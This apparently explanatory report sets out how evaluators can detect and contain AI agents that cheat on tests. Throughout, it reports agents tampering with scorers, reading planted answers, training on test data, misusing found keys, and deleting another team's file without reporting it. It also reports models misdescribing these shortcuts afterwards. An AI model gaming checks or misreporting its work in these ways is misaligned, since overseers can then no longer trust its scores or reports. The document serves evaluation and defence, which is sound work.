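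Researchers call this reward hacking. It is a known side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. When a shortcut produces the result, the training rewards the shortcut too. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which rolled back a training run after agents learned, among other things, to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. The honesty score alone would have shown an improvement.

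### When an organisation should have checked

The organisation that runs a test decides which files the agent can reach, so it is the natural one to hold responsible for checking whether the agent interfered with the test. Saying that it never expected interference was a fair excuse a few years ago but is much weaker now. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they could tell that users didn't want this. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, warned evaluators that agents can use their tools to cheat. The center's parent agency, NIST, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the benchmarks.

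After these warnings, an organisation that lets an agent edit the scorer and publishes the score unchecked is responsible for any error, even if it suspected nothing. It deserves more blame if checking would have been easy, the score was implausibly good, or a release depended on the score. It might also be liable under the law, since the good-faith defence in California's SB 53 covers only statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. By late 2026, it would be hard to argue that reporting a score was reasonable if the agent could have rewritten the test and nobody had checked whether it did.

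Asking an agent about its behavior isn't an adequate check. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in British government cyber tests took banned shortcuts, and when testers asked about it afterwards, the models said this was wrong less than half the time. An agent's stated intentions aren't reliable either. In one of Phan and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next step.

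### Comparing the reported score with the true one

The most direct check is to calculate the score twice, once with the program in the agent's workspace and once with a program the agent can't change. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) recorded a reported score and a "true" score for every run. Each agent had to improve a small machine-learning model at one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising objects in pictures, or judging whether a sentence was positive or negative. The agents ran on two open language models, TinyLlama (about 1 billion parameters) and a Qwen model (about 7 billion).

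The researchers tried four levels of protection: leaving everything open, locking the scorer by using a clean outside copy, blocking access to the test data during training, and using both protections. They first ran scripted attacks to find out what an agent could do, then ran ordinary agents that were told to improve the score but were not told to cheat.

| Protection | Scripted tampering with the scorer succeeded | Scripted use of test data succeeded | Ordinary runs with a compromised score | Extra running time, ordinary runs |
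|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |
| Scorer locked | 0% | 100% | 0% | about 25–31% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% | a few percent |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | about 25–31% |

Each level of protection was tested against 120 scripted attacks per model. Zero successes in 120 attacks is good evidence that the combined protection works against these particular attacks, though their true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

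The 50% figure is much less informative. It was the same for both models, and the researchers had split the runs equally between two types of agent, so one type may have edited the scorer every time and the other never. Atinafu and Cohen also count any change to the scoring program as attempted tampering, which could include harmless edits, although many reported scores were well above the true ones. Both language models were far weaker than the agents companies use in late 2026. The study is therefore better evidence of which protections work than of how often agents cheat.

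Comparing the two scores also can't reveal every kind of cheating. Suppose an agent trains a model on the test answers, so that the model gets 97% of the test right but only 80% of new cases. A clean scorer will also give it 97%, because its answers to the test are correct. This is why locking the scorer did nothing to stop the use of test data. Atinafu and Cohen looked for such use by logging which files each training run opened. They found no attempts by ordinary agents, but they acknowledge that their logging can miss files opened through a separate program. A held-out test kept outside the agent's workspace would be a better safeguard.

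The two scores sometimes differ even when the agent hasn't cheated. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, they differed in 7 of 120 cases with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases "inconclusive". When the agent could edit the scorer, the program for the true score was also in the agent's workspace, so the agent could have hidden a difference by altering both programs in the same way.

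Locking the scorer is worth the extra time for any important score. At the upper end of the range, a ten-hour test would take about 13 hours. In the control runs, both protections together added only about 2%, so most of the extra time comes from checking agents that make many changes. But once an organisation locks the scorer, the reported score always equals the true one, so the gap between them no longer indicates gaming. The organisation should then count how often the agent tries to edit the scorer, because an agent that tries in every run and fails may succeed in a workplace with weaker protection.

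### Making the score depend on a check for cheating

An organisation that detects cheating still has to decide what to do with the score. PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train other models, counts a score only if the run passes a check for cheating. According to *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, some agents trained on test data, some downloaded a model that somebody else had already improved, and some misused access keys they had found. A clean scorer would not reveal a downloaded model, because the model may be as good as its score suggests even though the agent didn't do the work of training it.

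A gate works better than a small penalty. If cheating adds 40 points and the penalty is 10, an agent that cheats still gains 30 points.

The organisation also needs a rule for the runs that fail the check. Suppose an agent does 20 runs. It averages 30 points in the 16 runs where it works honestly and scores 80 in each of the four where it cheats. The average is 40 if all the runs count, 30 if the evaluator drops the four dishonest ones, and 24 if those four score zero. Dropping them could overstate the agent's performance, because agents may cheat mostly on the tasks they find hardest, and the average would then cover only the easier ones. Counting a dishonest run as a failure avoids this. For the refund agent, that would mean counting a scenario as a violation whenever someone or something had tampered with its result.

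A gate can block only the cheating that its detector catches. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect cheating on programming tasks, using human review to verify them. An AI judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. The third method, checking for edits to the test files, is easy but can't detect a program that has the expected answers written into it.

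The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the British cyber tests, also used an AI monitor. It tested the monitor on cheating that people had already identified, and it treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Evaluators who use a gate should publish the same kind of information. If an agent cheats in 20 of 100 runs and the monitor catches 16 of those, 84 runs pass and 4 of them, or about 5%, still involve cheating.

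### Keeping a record of every attempt

A check for cheating can't cover runs that left no record. Wong (2026), in *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, published in November 2026, tested a system that keeps a complete record of an agent's attempts, including the failures. The agent proposes one change at a time to a program that trains a model. Separate software, outside the agent's control, handles each trial:

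1. It writes a marker to show that a trial has begun.
2. It checks that the change affects only files the agent may edit.
3. It has the training run carried out and reads the score.
4. It keeps the change if the score improved and discards it otherwise.
5. It adds one permanent record, whatever happened, and removes the marker.

If the computer crashes during a trial, the marker stays behind. The software will not start another trial until the unfinished one is recorded as a failure.

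Wong ran 1,445 trials on six tasks, from simple statistical models to training a small language model. About 16% produced an improvement that the software kept, 46% ran properly without improving anything, and 38% failed. To show what a less careful system would lose, Wong also ran 50 trials with a log that left out failures, and 43 of them went unrecorded. In one group of 30, every trial failed, so the log was empty, just as it would have been if nobody had run the experiment.

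The comparison shows why an auditor can't work out the number of attempts from a list of successes. The 43 missing trials don't show how much a typical log leaves out. Wong explains that the log was designed to omit failures, so the share of trials it lost was the failure rate, and that Wong chose the two tasks for their different failure rates.

A complete record also helps readers judge whether an improvement is real. In one series of 20 trials, the agent raised a model's score from 0.7747 to 0.7827. Wong notes that training runs ordinarily vary by this much, and warns against treating the gain as evidence of a better model. A reader who saw only the final score and the four successful changes would probably be more impressed.

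The records also exposed a faulty experiment. Wong had predicted that agents would repeat fewer bad ideas if they could see a summary of earlier trials, and fewer still if they could also see why those trials had failed. Only one of three short comparisons on one task matched the full prediction. Hashes of the code showed that each condition in that comparison had started with code the previous condition had changed, so the comparison was not a fair test of the prediction.

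Such a record includes only trials run through the software, so an auditor who repeats a measurement should still compare the record with usage logs.

### Measuring how many successes are false

The gaming rate that *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes for personal agents, the share of claimed successes that are false, applies after the work is done. If the agent never reports a real success as a failure, then

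true success rate = claimed success rate × (1 − gaming rate).

Suppose an agent claims success on 80% of its tasks one month and on 88% the next. Someone checks a random sample of the claims each month and finds that the gaming rate rose from 5% to 20%.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed success rate | 80% | 88% |
| Gaming rate | 5% | 20% |
| True success rate | 76% | 70.4% |

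The headline figure rose by eight points while the agent got worse. A rise in the gaming rate therefore invalidates any comparison of the headline figures, because gaming accounts for a larger share of the later one. A high but steady gaming rate would distort the comparison less, though both figures would still be too high. The operator should publish the corrected rate with a margin of error that reflects the sample size.

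The paper also claims an upper limit on the gaming rate. If independent checks catch a false claim with probabilities s₁, s₂ and so on, the limit is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Two checks that each catch half of the false claims limit the undetected ones to 25% of all the claims an agent originally made. The gaming rate can still exceed 25%, because in the paper's own model a check corrects the false claims it catches, which leaves fewer claims in total. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20 of 100 hard tasks and claims to have succeeded on all of them. The two checks catch 60 of the 80 false claims. That leaves 20 true claims and 20 false ones, so the gaming rate is 50%. On easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 90 times in 100, the rate would be under 3%. An operator who treats 25% as the limit on the gaming rate would check least adequately on the tasks where agents fail most.

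In the paper's simulation, combining checks with rewards for verified work reduced the gaming rate from 33.3% to 11.5%. The simulated agents responded to checks as the simulation specified, so real agents might respond quite differently.

### Two cheating rates for the same model

Buyers can also compare models by how often they cheat on standard tests, but the rates depend heavily on the test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released CheatBench in September 2026, and the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11.2% on CheatBench and 4.1% on the tracker's test of reward hacking. The table compares three models with published results on both. The tracker's figures come from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

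| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Phan and colleagues designed CheatBench to tempt agents to cheat. Each task makes clear that the agent should do its own work, for example by presenting the task as a job interview, and most also contain a clue to where the agent could find an answer. Finding the clue doesn't count as cheating, but following it to the answer does. In several tasks, honest work can't pass the automatic checker, so the agent keeps failing while the forbidden answer remains available. Reading a few lines of that answer usually counts as cheating, even if the agent later admits to reading them or never uses them.

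The tracker's test covers a wider range of misconduct than CheatBench. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). An agent fails if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. CheatBench has no equivalent task, so an agent could score well on it and still delete other people's files.

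Much of the difference in Opus 5.5's scores comes from how CheatBench combines its results. The overall figure is an equally weighted average of ten categories. Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks but in none of the tasks in five other categories. Without mathematics, the model's average would be about 5.6%, fairly close to the tracker's 4.1%. One of the ten categories measures sycophancy, which isn't cheating in the usual sense, by how far the model shifts its estimate of a probability towards the user's opinion.

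The tracker's small differences may be due to luck. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. If each of the 25 scenarios ran five times, that is one failure in 125 runs, and 4.1% is about five. Five failures in 125 runs is consistent with a true rate of roughly 1% to 9%, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as one failure against five about a fifth of the time. The real uncertainty is larger, because repeated runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result. The gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be luck.

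### Using a cheating rate as an indicator

Small changes to a test can matter as much as the choice of model. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to the instructions, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 47.4% to 2.8%, Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 46% to 13.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Telling the models to do their own work also lowered most of their scores, but Gemini's rose slightly. In a separate chess test, changing one sentence so that the task no longer seemed impossible cut Astra's cheating from 90% to 15% of 20 games.

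How often a model cheats also depends on the software that connects it to its tools. Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, cheated in 41.6% of tasks on average with Meta's own software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. An operator that builds its own software can't assume that a published rate applies to its agent.

Given these results, developers could easily game a cheating rate by adding a warning for the test and leaving it out of the product. But an operator that puts the same warning in its agent's everyday instructions may reduce the risk of actual cheating. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that such instructions can sometimes work, but that smarter agents may find new ways around them.

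Models often recognise tests, so a low cheating rate may partly reflect better behaviour under observation. On CheatBench, however, cheating was more common in runs where agents voiced suspicion that they were being tested (74.6%) than in the rest (62.3%).

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, gives the reason to pay attention to these tests. That is plausible, but the rate of cheating doesn't show how serious the problems would be when the stakes are higher. METR found in 2025 that one model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

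A public cheating rate is therefore most useful for deciding how closely to check an agent. An operator that reports a 99% success rate for Opus 5.5 can't correct it by subtracting 4.1% or 11.2%, because neither rate was measured on the operator's own tasks. But if an agent runs on a model that cheats in more than half of the scenarios, its operator should be very reluctant to publish any score the agent could have altered.

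The operator can get a more relevant rate by planting a decoy answer file in some of its own ordinary evaluations, making clear that the agent must not use it, and recording every attempt to open it. If the agent opens the decoy in 12 of 200 runs, its cheating rate for that temptation is 6%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 10%. The operator should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, because a more capable replacement can make a previously sound metric unreliable. On CheatBench's protein-design task, the older GPT-5 cheated in 5% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 70%.
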